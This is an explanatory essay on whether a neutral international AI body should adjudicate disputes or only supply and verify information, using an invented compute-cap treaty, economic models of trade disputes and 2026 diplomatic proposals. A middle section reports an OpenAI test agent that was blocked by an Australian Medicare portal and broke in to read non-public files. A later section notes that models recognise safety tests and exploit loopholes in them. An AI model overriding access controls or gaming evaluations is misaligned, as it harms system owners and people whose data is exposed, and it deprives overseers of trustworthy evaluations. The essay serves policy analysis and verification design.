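# What a Neutral Body Should Do in an International AI Agreement: Ruling on Disputes or Supplying Information

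## The functions a neutral body can have

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of promises between governments, such as to test powerful models before release or to keep the largest training runs below a certain size. Agreements in other fields often come with a neutral body, which is an international organisation, panel or office that acts for all the parties without taking sides. Some of these bodies only collect and check information, and some carry messages between governments in dispute. Others adjudicate, which means they decide under agreed rules whether a state has broken its obligations, as World Trade Organization panels do in trade. A ruling is binding if the parties are legally obliged to follow it, even if no one can force them to. Governments have not yet decided which of these functions, if any, they want a body to perform for AI.

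Suppose a group of states signs a treaty that caps training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, at $10^{26}$ per model (engineers often write this as $10^{26}$ FLOP). State A notices that a data centre in State B is drawing far more electricity than it used to, and suspects a training run over the limit. State B replies that the machines are only running a model for customers, and that it trained this model long ago. Neither government can order the other to do anything.

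### Why states that cannot be compelled set up neutral bodies

A treaty like this one has no outside enforcer, so it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each state complies because it would lose more than it gained by breaking the treaty. The losses come from how other states respond once they learn of a breach. They may drop their own restraint or stop selling chips to the offender. States that the breach did not harm may also penalize the offender, and these penalties are called third-party sanctions.

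A small calculation shows where information comes into this. Let $G$ be what a state gains from one breach, $V$ the yearly value to it of the treaty staying in force, $\delta$ the weight it gives to next year relative to this year, and $p$ the chance that the others find out. If the treaty collapses for good whenever they do, a breach does not pay so long as

$$G \le p \cdot \frac{\delta V}{1-\delta}.$$

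Suppose $V = 1$ and $\delta = 0.9$, so the future of the treaty is worth 9, and the gain from cheating is $G = 3$. If the other states would catch one breach in five ($p = 0.2$), the expected loss is 1.8, which is less than the gain, so the state cheats. If they would catch one in two ($p = 0.5$), the expected loss is 4.5 and the state complies. Inspectors can raise $p$, and so change the state's decision without anyone gaining power over it.

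Accuracy matters too, because a monitoring system that raises false alarms can be worse than one that misses more breaches but raises none. Suppose false alarms give the treaty a 10% chance of collapsing each year, even when everyone complies. The treaty's future is then worth only about 4.7, because it will probably collapse by mistake eventually, and cheating raises the yearly risk of collapse only from 10% to 50%. The expected loss from a breach therefore drops to about 1.9, and the state cheats after all.

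(The model is crude. Real governments punish by degrees, and punishing costs them something as well. More worryingly for AI, a state might believe that one big training run would win it a lasting lead over everybody else. Then $G$ could exceed anything on the right-hand side, and neither better information nor an unenforced ruling would hold the treaty together.)

The accuser and the accused can both want neutral inspectors, one to confirm the accusation and the other to refute it. State A will use its own satellites and spies, but State C has good reason to doubt an accusation from a rival that would like to see B penalised, and A may not want to reveal how it got its information. B is very unlikely to open its data centre to A's engineers, but it might open it to an office that it helped to set up. If B is innocent, it has a lot to gain from doing so, because C has no more reason to believe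 B's denial than A's accusation.

An unenforced ruling works the same way as a published measurement. It gives every party the same answer at the same time, and any consequences for the offender still come from what those parties do next. The difference in strength between adjudicating and supplying information is therefore smaller than it first seems. The choice should depend on which questions the parties can answer for themselves once they have the facts.

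### Five steps from a suspicion to a response

Handling a suspected breach involves a sequence of steps. One body could do all of them, several bodies could divide them, or the states could keep some for themselves.

1. Observe. Someone collects the raw signals: satellite pictures, electricity use, chip shipments, company records, tips from staff.
2. Establish the facts. Fact-finding means establishing what happened without saying whether it broke a rule. For B's data centre this is largely a matter of estimation. If 100,000 chips each do $10^{15}$ operations a second at full speed, and a training run keeps them at 40% of that for 30 days, the run comes to about $1.04 \times 10^{26}$ operations, just over the cap. If it lasted 20 days it comes to $0.69 \times 10^{26}$, well under. An electricity bill alone will not tell these apart from a month of serving customers.
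3. Interpret the rule. Suppose that everyone now accepts the numbers: B trained a model with $0.7 \times 10^{26}$ operations, and some months later trained it further with another $0.5 \times 10^{26}$. Did the second round enlarge the old model, or did it make a new one with its own allowance? That is a question about the words of the treaty, and no measurement answers it.
4. Declare a breach. Someone applies the rule, so read, to the facts, and states on behalf of the treaty's parties that B has broken it.
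5. Authorise or limit the response. A wants to cut off B's supply of chips for five years. A body with this power could allow that, shorten it or refuse it.

Verification means checking by inspection, measurement or records that a state does what it has promised. It covers the first two steps. It also comes close to the fourth, because finding that a state has done what it promised is already partly a verdict. A proposal that asks only for verification leaves open who should draw the conclusion.

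An information-only body collects, checks or publishes information but has no power to declare a breach, so it stops after the second step. How much this matters depends on the rule. If the body publishes a figure of $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ for a single unbroken run, every government can compare it with the cap, and a formal declaration would add little. For the two-stage model, publishing both figures would not resolve the disagreement between A and B, because each has a reading of the treaty that suits it, and third states will be tempted to side with their friends. The body also cannot do anything about A's five-year embargo, which B may regard as a worse offence than its own.

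The boundary after step two is also less clear than it looks in a numbered list. An inspector who has to choose between 30% and 40% as the likely load on the chips may be deciding the whole case, even under a mandate not to judge.

Mediation can happen at several points in the chain. An honest broker here means a mediator whom both sides trust to carry messages, keep confidences and propose terms that neither is bound to accept. Before step two, the mediator could look for conditions under which B would admit inspectors without exposing its commercial secrets. At step three, the mediator might get A and B to agree on how to count future training, without either conceding anything about the past. After a declared breach, the mediator could help negotiate a timetable for B's return to compliance. Formal models of conflict distinguish a mediator from an arbitrator, a third party whose decision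 is enforced once both sides have agreed to take part, which is a strong condition between states.

### What researchers have asked of AI institutions

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions that often serve as a starting point for the debate about AI. Four concern science and technology: supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI (the most capable current models), and spreading access to it. The other four concern international rulemaking and enforcement: setting safety norms and standards, supporting their implementation, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips and data.

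Most of the eight functions fall outside the five steps. Research and access have no direct bearing on whether a particular state kept a particular promise, standards are set before anyone can break them, and controlling inputs makes a breach harder to commit. Only monitoring compliance falls clearly within the steps, at observation and fact-finding. It also extends a little beyond those two, because Ho and colleagues include issuing certificates and licences in it, and refusing a licence is a judgement with consequences. Settling disputes between states is not among the eight, although the heading includes the word "enforcement".

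The gap matters most for a treaty like the one in the invented case. Ho and colleagues also match functions to goals, and they mark only monitoring and input control with a plain "yes" for managing geopolitical risk (states cutting corners because they fear falling behind one another). They are cautious even about these two. The standard-setting organisation they describe would only "possibly" monitor compliance, and they expect adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult, though they think it may be feasible where the rivalry is on a smaller scale.

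Leaving disputes out is defensible, because in 2023 there were few international obligations on AI to dispute, and the same paper found early standards but little implementation support, oversight or certification. One could reasonably argue for building the monitoring first and the court later. But a government deciding whether to let inspectors in will want to know what can happen to it as a result of their report. If nobody has settled that, the monitoring may be harder to get.

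Maas and Villalobos's literature review (2023), *International AI Institutions*, sorts 49 proposals for new AI institutions into seven models: scientific consensus-building, political consensus-building and norm-setting, coordination of policy and regulation, enforcement of standards or restrictions, stabilisation and emergency response, joint research, and distribution of benefits or access. Adjudication is not one of the seven. An enforcement proposal might well include some way of ruling on breaches, since somebody has to decide that a state is in breach before enforcement can begin. Still, the lack of a separate model for adjudication, when joint research has one, suggests that few of the proposals centre on ruling on disputes.

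Many of the proposed bodies that supply information would not supply the kind that a treaty on compute would need. The usual template is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. *International AI Institutions* quotes its motto of being "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". A body of this kind reports on the state of a technology rather than on what a particular state has done. A 2023 proposal by Mulgan and others for a Global AI Observatory comes closer, since it would keep a standardised database of incidents and a registry of crucial AI systems, both of which an inspector could use, but the observatory is meant to inform policy in general.

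Maas and Villalobos argue that proposals modelled on decades-old organisations often underestimate how much conditions have changed, including a shift in United States policy away from treaties and towards nonbinding agreements. This shift matters particularly for adjudication, because a tribunal needs an obligation to apply. If states only exchange nonbinding statements, a neutral body can still find facts and mediate, but a court would have almost nothing to rule on.

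### What governments and the UN had on the table in late 2026

The texts that governments and the UN put forward in the autumn of 2026 closely resemble the research literature. On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal during the UN's annual gathering in New York. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) has 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission. They ask companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluation, and governments for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to look into founding an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene governments once models pass certain capability thresholds.

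That gives the institution three functions, none of which is adjudication. The wording leaves important questions open. "Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors or helping governments to inspect each other. States would be convened because of what a model can do, not because someone had broken a rule, but someone would first have to establish that the model had crossed the threshold, and companies and governments may well contest that. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) noted that the call has no binding force, creates no agency and fixes no thresholds. Støre nonetheless compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026). If he meant this literally, he was asking for more than the text does, because the IAEA's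 governing board can find a state in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations and report it to the Security Council.

Which countries have not signed may matter more than the wording. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed at the launch. Most of the companies that build frontier models are in the United States and China, so a cap on training compute would bind few of them without those two countries. Two days after the launch, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A government that holds this view might conceivably tolerate an office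 that pools incident reports, but it seems unlikely to accept a tribunal.

Some of the absentees were more willing to discuss evaluation. France led the next initiative, a remote meeting on 9 November in which the prime ministers of Britain and Japan took part. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) covers transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification, and its first commitment is to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Non-sensitive results would go into a public directory, an almost purely informational function. The communiqué set no timetable or sanctions regime, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

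Two weeks later President Macron did raise consequences. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported that he argued in a video message that access to markets should be conditional on agreeing to the Paris principles. Shutting a company or a country out of a market is a response, and his proposal skips much of the chain that leads to one. If access depends on anything more than a signature, someone has to decide who has met the condition. Unless that job is given to someone else, the governments that control the markets would do it.

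In June 2026 OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist had already proposed something more ambitious. They wrote that an international organisation should let the world "take coordinated action, including slowing frontier development when needed", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. The decision to slow development would also be about danger. If a state carried on regardless, the separate question of whether it had broken an obligation would soon arise.

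The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had welcomed the September call and repeated its three functions (WAM, *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models*, 2026). On 23 November, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, he asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risk within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). By the close of the summit, he had made a weaker request, calling on states to "begin discussions", according to dpa-AFX.

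UA.News' *Генсек ООН Гутерреш закликав обговорити глобальні правила безпеки ШІ*, relaying the UN's news service, lists the framework's contents as common safety measures, agreed approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, minimum transparency, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. The list does not include adjudication. Guterres wants oversight of the models, and a body that checks a company's model has no obvious standing to say that a government broke its word, though "oversight" could in principle be stretched to cover that. According to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, the aim of the summit was to find shared principles and methods that states could adapt to their own systems, rather than a treaty or binding rules.

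Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so the follow-up depends on his successor and on the UN's scheduled meetings. The General Assembly scheduled an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* says the plenary is meant to build political support for the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN's forum for all member states. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, where the UN's scientific panel on AI presented a preliminary report, and it meets again in New York on 3–4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) predicts that the chairs of the second meeting will work towards "common understandings" on priority areas. It also warns that including every state gives the forum its legitimacy but makes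 agreement on substance harder. As described, the plenary and the Dialogue are for convening and building consensus, and neither is set up to rule on anything.

The proposal most likely to force a choice between ruling on disputes and supplying information is the UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards, which Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed on 26 September. He cited the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, as the model for technical standards and the IAEA as the model for verification. Biometric Update observes that these two jobs require different institutions. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration urging the General Assembly to open negotiations. The Biometric Update article lists two matters a convention would still have to settle, which are whether one country would recognise another's evaluations and whether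 the international body or national governments would handle enforcement. Both are likely to cause disputes. If State B's own institute certifies a model and State A refuses to accept the certificate, the convention will need a rule on who, if anyone, decides between them.

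## Sorting the disagreements the body will have to handle

States in a compute treaty can disagree about what happened, what a rule means, whether an exception applies, what to do where the treaty has no rule, and whether the terms are still acceptable. Better measurement can settle disagreements about what happened, but it helps much less with the others. Whether a body that only supplies information would be enough therefore depends largely on which disagreements turn out to be common.

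### The compute case with numbers

Take the invented treaty again, with its cap of $10^{26}$ operations per training run, but with State A now under suspicion. A declares a run of $7 \times 10^{25}$ operations. State B has worked out from satellite pictures and shipping records that A ran 40,000 chips for 100 days, and that each chip can do $10^{15}$ operations a second. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so at full speed the chips would have done

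$$40{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 8.64 \times 10^{6} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{26}$$

operations. Chips do not reach full speed in training, because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from one another. At 40% utilisation (the share of the maximum that a run actually achieves) the total is about $1.4 \times 10^{26}$, a breach. At 20% it is about $0.7 \times 10^{26}$, which is what A declared. The run crosses the cap at about 29%. Neither government has to be lying: B may have assumed competent engineers, while A knows that its engineers spent weeks restarting a run that kept crashing.

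Suppose A lets inspectors read the machines' logs, and they find 20%. B accepts this but points out that, before the run, A used an older model to write much of the text the new model learned from. That took another $4 \times 10^{25}$ operations. If those count, the total is $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ and A has broken the treaty. A replies that the cap applies to training, and that writing text is not training. B replies that A did those operations only to train the new model. The two governments agree on every number but still disagree about whether A has broken the treaty.

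### What each disagreement calls for

The dispute over utilisation calls for fact-finding, which an information-only body can do if both governments trust its inspectors. But the inspectors may only be able to give a range. If the logs are incomplete and utilisation was between 25% and 35%, the run was between $0.86 \times 10^{26}$ and $1.2 \times 10^{26}$, and someone has to decide who gets the benefit of the doubt. The drafters could settle this in advance, for instance by putting the burden of proof on the state that owns the chips.

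The dispute over generated data calls for an agreed interpretation of the word "training". A tribunal could supply one, or a mediator could help A and B agree on one. The treaty's members could also vote on one, though A's friends might block it. Experts could publish an estimate of how much such data adds to a model's abilities, but B would cite the estimate and A would answer that the treaty limits operations, not abilities.

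Disputes over exceptions involve both fact and judgement. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes a treaty regime built around a compute threshold and suggests that it should still permit some training, such as runs aimed at narrow, safe domains. Suppose the invented treaty has such an exception, and A claims it for an oversized model that designs proteins. Inspectors can report what data went into the model and how it performs on tests, but somebody still has to decide whether protein design is "narrow" and "safe", either by ruling afterwards or by licensing the model beforehand. Governments may also claim exceptions for the sites they least want inspected. Barnett raises the possibility that states will be unwilling to have the chips in their military data centres tracked.

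A gap is different from a vague word because there is no wording to interpret. Suppose a company in A splits one training job across twenty small sites, each below the size that inspectors must watch under the treaty, and the drafters never considered the possibility. The members can write a new rule or let a body write one for them. Letting a body write rules gives it much more power than letting it interpret them, since states would be accepting obligations they had never seen when they signed.

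Finally, B may come to think that $10^{26}$ is too high because smaller models have become dangerous, or A may think it is too low because it locks in a rival's lead. Neither government has broken or misread the agreement, so a tribunal has nothing to rule on. The governments have to renegotiate, perhaps with a mediator and a shared technical assessment. But a government that has come to dislike the cap may not admit it, because it has every reason to argue instead that the word "training" is unclear. If a tribunal takes that argument at face value, it will rule on the wording and leave the disagreement about the cap unresolved.

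### What a dispute body adds to an incomplete contract

Economists call an agreement an incomplete contract if it does not specify what each party must do in every situation that could arise. Trade agreements are a well-studied international example. In *Trade Agreements as Incomplete Contracts*, Giovanni Maggi (2011) observes that most disputes at the World Trade Organization (WTO) concern vague provisions or matters the text does not cover, and that relatively few are about enforcing a clear obligation. One reason is that detail is hard to negotiate. In Maggi's model with Henrik Horn and Robert Staiger, each additional policy or contingency makes the treaty harder to write, and governments can do best by leaving some of them out.

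Another reason is that nobody can write rules for things that do not exist yet. In *International Agreements on Product Standards*, Battigalli and Maggi studied agreements that cannot set standards for future products, and identified conditions under which arbitrating the uncovered cases makes the parties better off. New AI methods pose much the same problem.

Drafters who leave parts of a treaty open also have to decide how much power a dispute body should have over those parts. Maggi and Staiger (2011), in *The Role of Dispute Settlement Procedures in International Trade Agreements*, treated the treaty's wording and the body's powers as a single choice. In their model, an importing government decides whether to protect an industry, an exporting government decides whether to complain, and the body rules with imperfect information. They considered giving the body the power to interpret vague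 obligations, fill gaps, or grant exceptions to rigid obligations. The best combination of wording and powers in the model depends on how accurate the body's information is.

| Accuracy of the body's information | Best form of treaty | Best mandate for the body |
|---|---|---|
| High | Leaves matters to governments' discretion | Fill the gaps |
| Middling | Vague obligations | Interpret them when disputes arise |
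| Poor | Vague or rigid obligations | No power to complete the treaty |

Modification is not in the table because it is never the best choice. However accurate the body is, it should not be able to void an obligation that the treaty states clearly. A tribunal can still apply an exception that the drafters wrote, but if the treaty has no exception for cancer research, this suggests that the tribunal should not excuse A from the compute cap on the ground that the model is for that purpose.

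A calculation much simpler than the model shows why accuracy matters so much. Suppose A would gain 3 from a doubtful practice if the body wrongly allowed it and nothing if the body stopped it, and fighting the case would reduce A's payoff by 0.5 whatever the ruling. If the body errs with probability $q$, A comes out ahead when $3q > 0.5$, or $q > 1/6$. An error rate of one in ten would therefore deter A, but one in three would not. The same calculation applies to B if B is tempted to complain about something harmless in the hope of a mistaken ruling.

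In Maggi and Staiger's model, a sufficiently accurate body can bring about the best possible outcome even though the treaty is very incomplete, disputes are costly and the body sometimes makes mistakes, because the prospect of a fairly accurate ruling is enough to make both governments behave. Disputes are more frequent when the body is less accurate, so a heavy caseload is a poor sign of success. Maggi and Staiger (2017) later proposed in *Learning by Ruling and Trade Disputes* that the decline in WTO disputes and rulings could be due to judges learning from earlier cases. An AI tribunal would start with no earlier cases to learn from.

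Should the body's rulings bind it in later cases? Precedent reduces later disputes by removing uncertainty about what the rules require, but according to Maggi it makes a dispute now more likely. He finds that precedent is more likely to help when rulings are inaccurate, and when governments care little about the future or are unlikely to deal with each other repeatedly. In a compute treaty, a new tribunal would probably make mistakes, which favors precedent, but the same few rival governments would deal with each other every year, which weighs against it.

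An accurate ruling on generated data would require a correct count of operations and also some idea of whether counting the data would leave the parties better off as a group. That depends on how much the data contributes to dangerous abilities. Barnett thinks researchers understand AI development too poorly to be sure of recognising the point after which governments can no longer restrain it, and a tribunal would have to rely on the same researchers. If the trade result carries over, a treaty with weak inspectors and uncertain science should not give its tribunal wide powers. Information would then be necessary for good adjudication as well as a possible substitute for it.

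It may not carry over to AI. Governments can often undo a bad trade ruling by changing a tariff, but a ruling that wrongly allows a dangerous AI model may be impossible to undo. The threat of a ruling also restrains only governments that expect the ruling to have consequences. Even in trade, a ruling need not end the dispute. In the model in *Trade Disputes and Settlement* (Maggi and Staiger 2018), governments may settle early, carry out the ruling, or negotiate a different settlement after it.

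Drafters could avoid some arguments over exceptions by letting a state exceed the limit if it compensates the others, which lawyers call a liability rule. In a separate model with Staiger, Maggi finds that such rules tend to work best when governments are very uncertain about the joint benefits of the obligation. But governments have no efficient way to compensate one another, and in trade the injured side usually takes its compensation by raising its own tariffs. The equivalent under a compute cap would be to let B do an oversized run too, which would do little to make anyone safer.

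### Whether precise drafting would remove the need for interpretation

A designer who distrusts tribunals might say that the drafters should simply define training compute properly, so that the only remaining disagreements are about facts, which an information-only body could handle.

The drafters could settle the dispute between A and B this way, by writing that operations used to generate training data count towards the cap. But does that include the operations behind text that the older model wrote for paying customers and A's company later reused? What if the company bought the data from a foreign supplier that kept no records of its computing? If three new models learn from the same data, do the operations count once or three times? The drafters can answer these questions too, but the treaty and the negotiation would both be longer. Maggi and Staiger (2014) note in *Rules, Disputes and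 Renegotiation* that the WTO agreement fills 24,000 pages and is still far from complete.

The pace of AI research makes the problem worse. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. After two years, a model that once needed $10^{26}$ operations would need about $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ at the slow end of that range and about $2.8 \times 10^{22}$ at the fast end. The cap would be as clear as it was on the day of signing, but it would no longer stop the models it was meant to stop.

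The drafters could have the cap fall automatically each year, but they would have to choose the rate. On the slow estimate the cap should fall to $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ after a year, and on the fast one to $1.7 \times 10^{24}$. Companies can also improve a model's results by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question, as with current "reasoning" models. Barnett treats this as a separate route to greater ability, and a limit on training compute does not cover it however carefully the drafters define training.

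Barnett's own answer is to restrict research that would undermine the cap, including research that increases general-purpose abilities. This restriction may well be necessary, but "general-purpose" is much vaguer than "$10^{26}$ operations", and inspectors would be checking what scientists are working on rather than what chips are doing. The cap would depend on this vaguer rule to stay useful.

Precise drafting is still useful because it can remove foreseeable arguments with little effort. The bottom row of Maggi and Staiger's table also gives some support to drafters who prefer a rigid text because they do not trust the body's information. But much of the work that precise drafting saves judges goes to negotiators, who would have to revise the terms often, perhaps every year. If the rivals cannot manage that, they may be better off with vaguer obligations and a body that can interpret them,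 provided it knows enough to do so.

### The Medicare portal incident

Several of these disagreements arose together in Australia in 2026. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was internally testing an AI agent (a model that can take actions such as using websites) by having it research public spending on medicine. When a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, blocked the agent from some information, the agent broke in and read non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs much of what followed from emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November.

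- 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia): the agent gets into the portal.
- 12 August: by this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after going back over old test and training runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff notice the message the next day.
- 15 September: Services Australia confirms the vulnerability, informs the Australian Signals Directorate (a digital intelligence agency) and takes the portal offline.
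- 19 September: the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear about it.
- 24 September: the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, calls the breach unacceptable in his address to the UN General Assembly, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) reported.
- 10 November: his government accepts all 18 recommendations of a rapid review.

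The two sides disagreed little about the basic facts. OpenAI had reported the access itself and said it found no evidence that patient records had been read, and Australian ministers described the impact as minor. But the facts came mostly from the company under suspicion. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. Services Australia did confirm the vulnerability with its own testers, and it checked its logs for anything the agent had done beyond what OpenAI admitted.

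Albanese and OpenAI did disagree about the delay. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long", while the company said it had been "validating and investigating the facts", as quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon later conceded that it is better to report early with partial information. An incident registry would also have to choose between early reports and more accurate ones. OpenAI had apparently broken no reporting rule, because both it and its rival Anthropic said notification was at the companies' discretion, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The recommendations include closing this gap with mandatory, time-bound reports.

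It is less clear whether the agent's access broke Australian law. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said in September that the incident raised that question. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a press report carried by Head Topics, stated in November that no current law had been broken. It also said that federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so no court or prosecutor seems to have decided the point.

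With no international body to turn to, Australia relied on its own agencies and on direct talks with OpenAI, including a conversation between Albanese and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The prime minister's department ran the rapid review with several other agencies, including Services Australia, whose own portal and slow response were part of the incident. Both the accused and the victim wanted some control over what the public learned. The government published the review's recommendations but not its findings, according to *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a blog that follows such incidents. The released messages also show Services Australia's security chief planning to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement.

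By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, so other governments would clearly have found an independent account of them useful. An information-only body with a reporting deadline and its own investigators could have supplied one, and perhaps saved Australia several weeks. An international tribunal would have had very little to rule on, because no treaty set out what OpenAI or the United States owed Australia.

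That could change as countries write their own rules. Albanese plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027, with a regulator that can impose significant penalties. If the regulator fines an American company over a test it ran in the United States, Washington may object that Australia has no authority over such tests. A full and accurate report of what the agent did would not settle that argument.

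## Gathering and checking the information

Governments that want to limit AI need general scientific information and evidence about particular states. The scientific questions include how capable current models are and how much a new model gains from text that an older model wrote. Scientists can assess these from published research, without entering a data centre or accusing anybody. It is harder to get evidence about a particular state, such as whether State B, in the invented treaty, used its data centre to train a model over the cap. The suspected government controls most of the access and may lose its supply of chips if the evidence shows a violation.

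### Scientific assessment for every government

The UN already has a body for general science, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution that states adopted without a vote, gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They synthesise existing research in one annual report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and can add thematic briefs.

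The resolution gives the panel no right to enter a laboratory, demand records or test a model. It also limits the panel to non-military matters, which is a serious gap for a compute treaty because military and civilian training runs work the same way. If B moved its run into a defence ministry's data centre, the panel would have to ignore even published research about it.

The panel released its first findings on 1 July 2026 and is due to produce a comprehensive report in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). Some of the findings would help a treaty designer. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers, and China 15%. If that is right, inspectors with access to two countries could cover most of that computing power. The panel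 also finds that most UN member states depend on AI systems they cannot inspect or audit. State C, which has to decide whether to believe A's accusation or B's denial, is probably one of them.

The United States objected even to this modest mandate. According to the Inquirer, a US representative said that her government would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence, and complained about how the UN had chosen the members. The panel still includes two Americans and two Chinese scientists, the most the resolution allows per country. Inspections would probably meet stronger objections, since this panel only reviews existing research.

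The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), produced outside the UN, reviews the evidence on the most capable general-purpose models. Governments started this series after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and its chair, Yoshua Bengio, also co-chairs the UN panel. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, and the countries listed include China but not the United States. The advisers gave only technical feedback. The writers had full discretion over the content, but they make no specific policy recommendations and do not speak for any government. They warn, for example, that safety testing before release has become harder because models more often recognise a test and exploit loopholes in it, but they do not propose what a treaty should do about that.

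Both groups could help the treaty's members set and revise the cap, but it would be a mistake to ask either group to investigate B as well. Governments helped nominate the UN panel's members and the advisers to Bengio and colleagues, and the UN panel publishes what its members broadly agree on. Such a group would find it very awkward to report that one of the nominating governments had cheated, and governments might start nominating people who would not report cheating.

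### Evidence about one data centre

Most research on compliance information is about engineering. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) distinguishes an agreement's rules, the institution that enforces them and settles disputes, and the technical means of checking compliance. It covers only the technical means and leaves aside legal and sovereignty objections. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, usefully divides inspectors' work into checking that a state's declarations are true and checking that the state has left nothing out.

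Suppose B declares that its data centre holds 100,000 chips and that they spent the past year serving customers. The declaration gives inspectors a definite claim to test, though it proves nothing by itself. If a log or a witness later contradicts it, B has at least made a false declaration, which the drafters can make a breach in its own right. Baker and colleagues point out that they could do the same with a refusal to cooperate. Declarations at this threshold have a domestic precedent. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) recounts in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that a 2023 US executive order required companies to notify the government of plans to train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The order never required companies to run any particular test, however, and the government revoked it in January 2025.

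Inspectors could start work almost at once if B let them in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes visits in which inspectors count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. These visits would confirm that B has 100,000 chips in the building but would not show what the chips had computed, because a chip looks the same whether it is training a model or running one for customers.

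To get from chips to operations, Scher and Thiergart suggest "compute accounting". The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors verify the entries, and B then argues that the remaining hours are too few for a forbidden run. In a year, 100,000 chips supply 876 million chip-hours. With the chip speed and 40% utilisation assumed earlier, a run at the cap takes

$$\frac{10^{26}}{0.4 \times 10^{15} \times 3600} \approx 69 \text{ million chip-hours,}$$

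which is only about 8% of the year's supply. Inspectors would have to verify 92% of the register before B's innocence followed from arithmetic.

Inspectors can get most of the assurance of a full check with far less work by sampling. They pick entries at random, rerun that work on computers that both sides trust, and see whether the results match. If B hid a run at the cap, about 8% of the register must be false, so 36 random checks would have roughly a 95% chance of finding a false entry. If B spread the same run over ten data centres of this size, only 0.8% of the entries would be false, and inspectors would need about 380 checks for the same chance, which still seems manageable.

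However, the calculation assumes that a false entry always fails the check. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool such checks as an unsolved problem, and Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". B would hand over parts of its most valuable software to run on someone else's machines.

Hardware can supply records that do not depend on B's bookkeeping. Logs from security features built into the chips could be the most detailed, but a government may distrust the company that made the chips, and older chips may need replacing. Devices attached to the cables between chips can record the data passing between them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a method of this kind, which yields raw evidence of how a cluster was used but does not address undeclared chips. Power meters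 are the least intrusive option, but Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to tell training from other work by power use when a well-resourced state is trying to disguise the training.

Governments could also limit the connections between chips in advance, which would make it easier to check whether a cluster is training a model. Chips that train a model together exchange huge volumes of data, while chips that serve customers mostly send out text. Scher and Thiergart would put chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, includes restrictions like this among its options, along with continuous on-site monitoring of declared clusters. If B had accepted slow connections from the start, inspectors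 could largely rule out a big training run by checking the cables. But engineers keep finding ways to train models across distant sites with less communication, so the limit would have to be tightened regularly.

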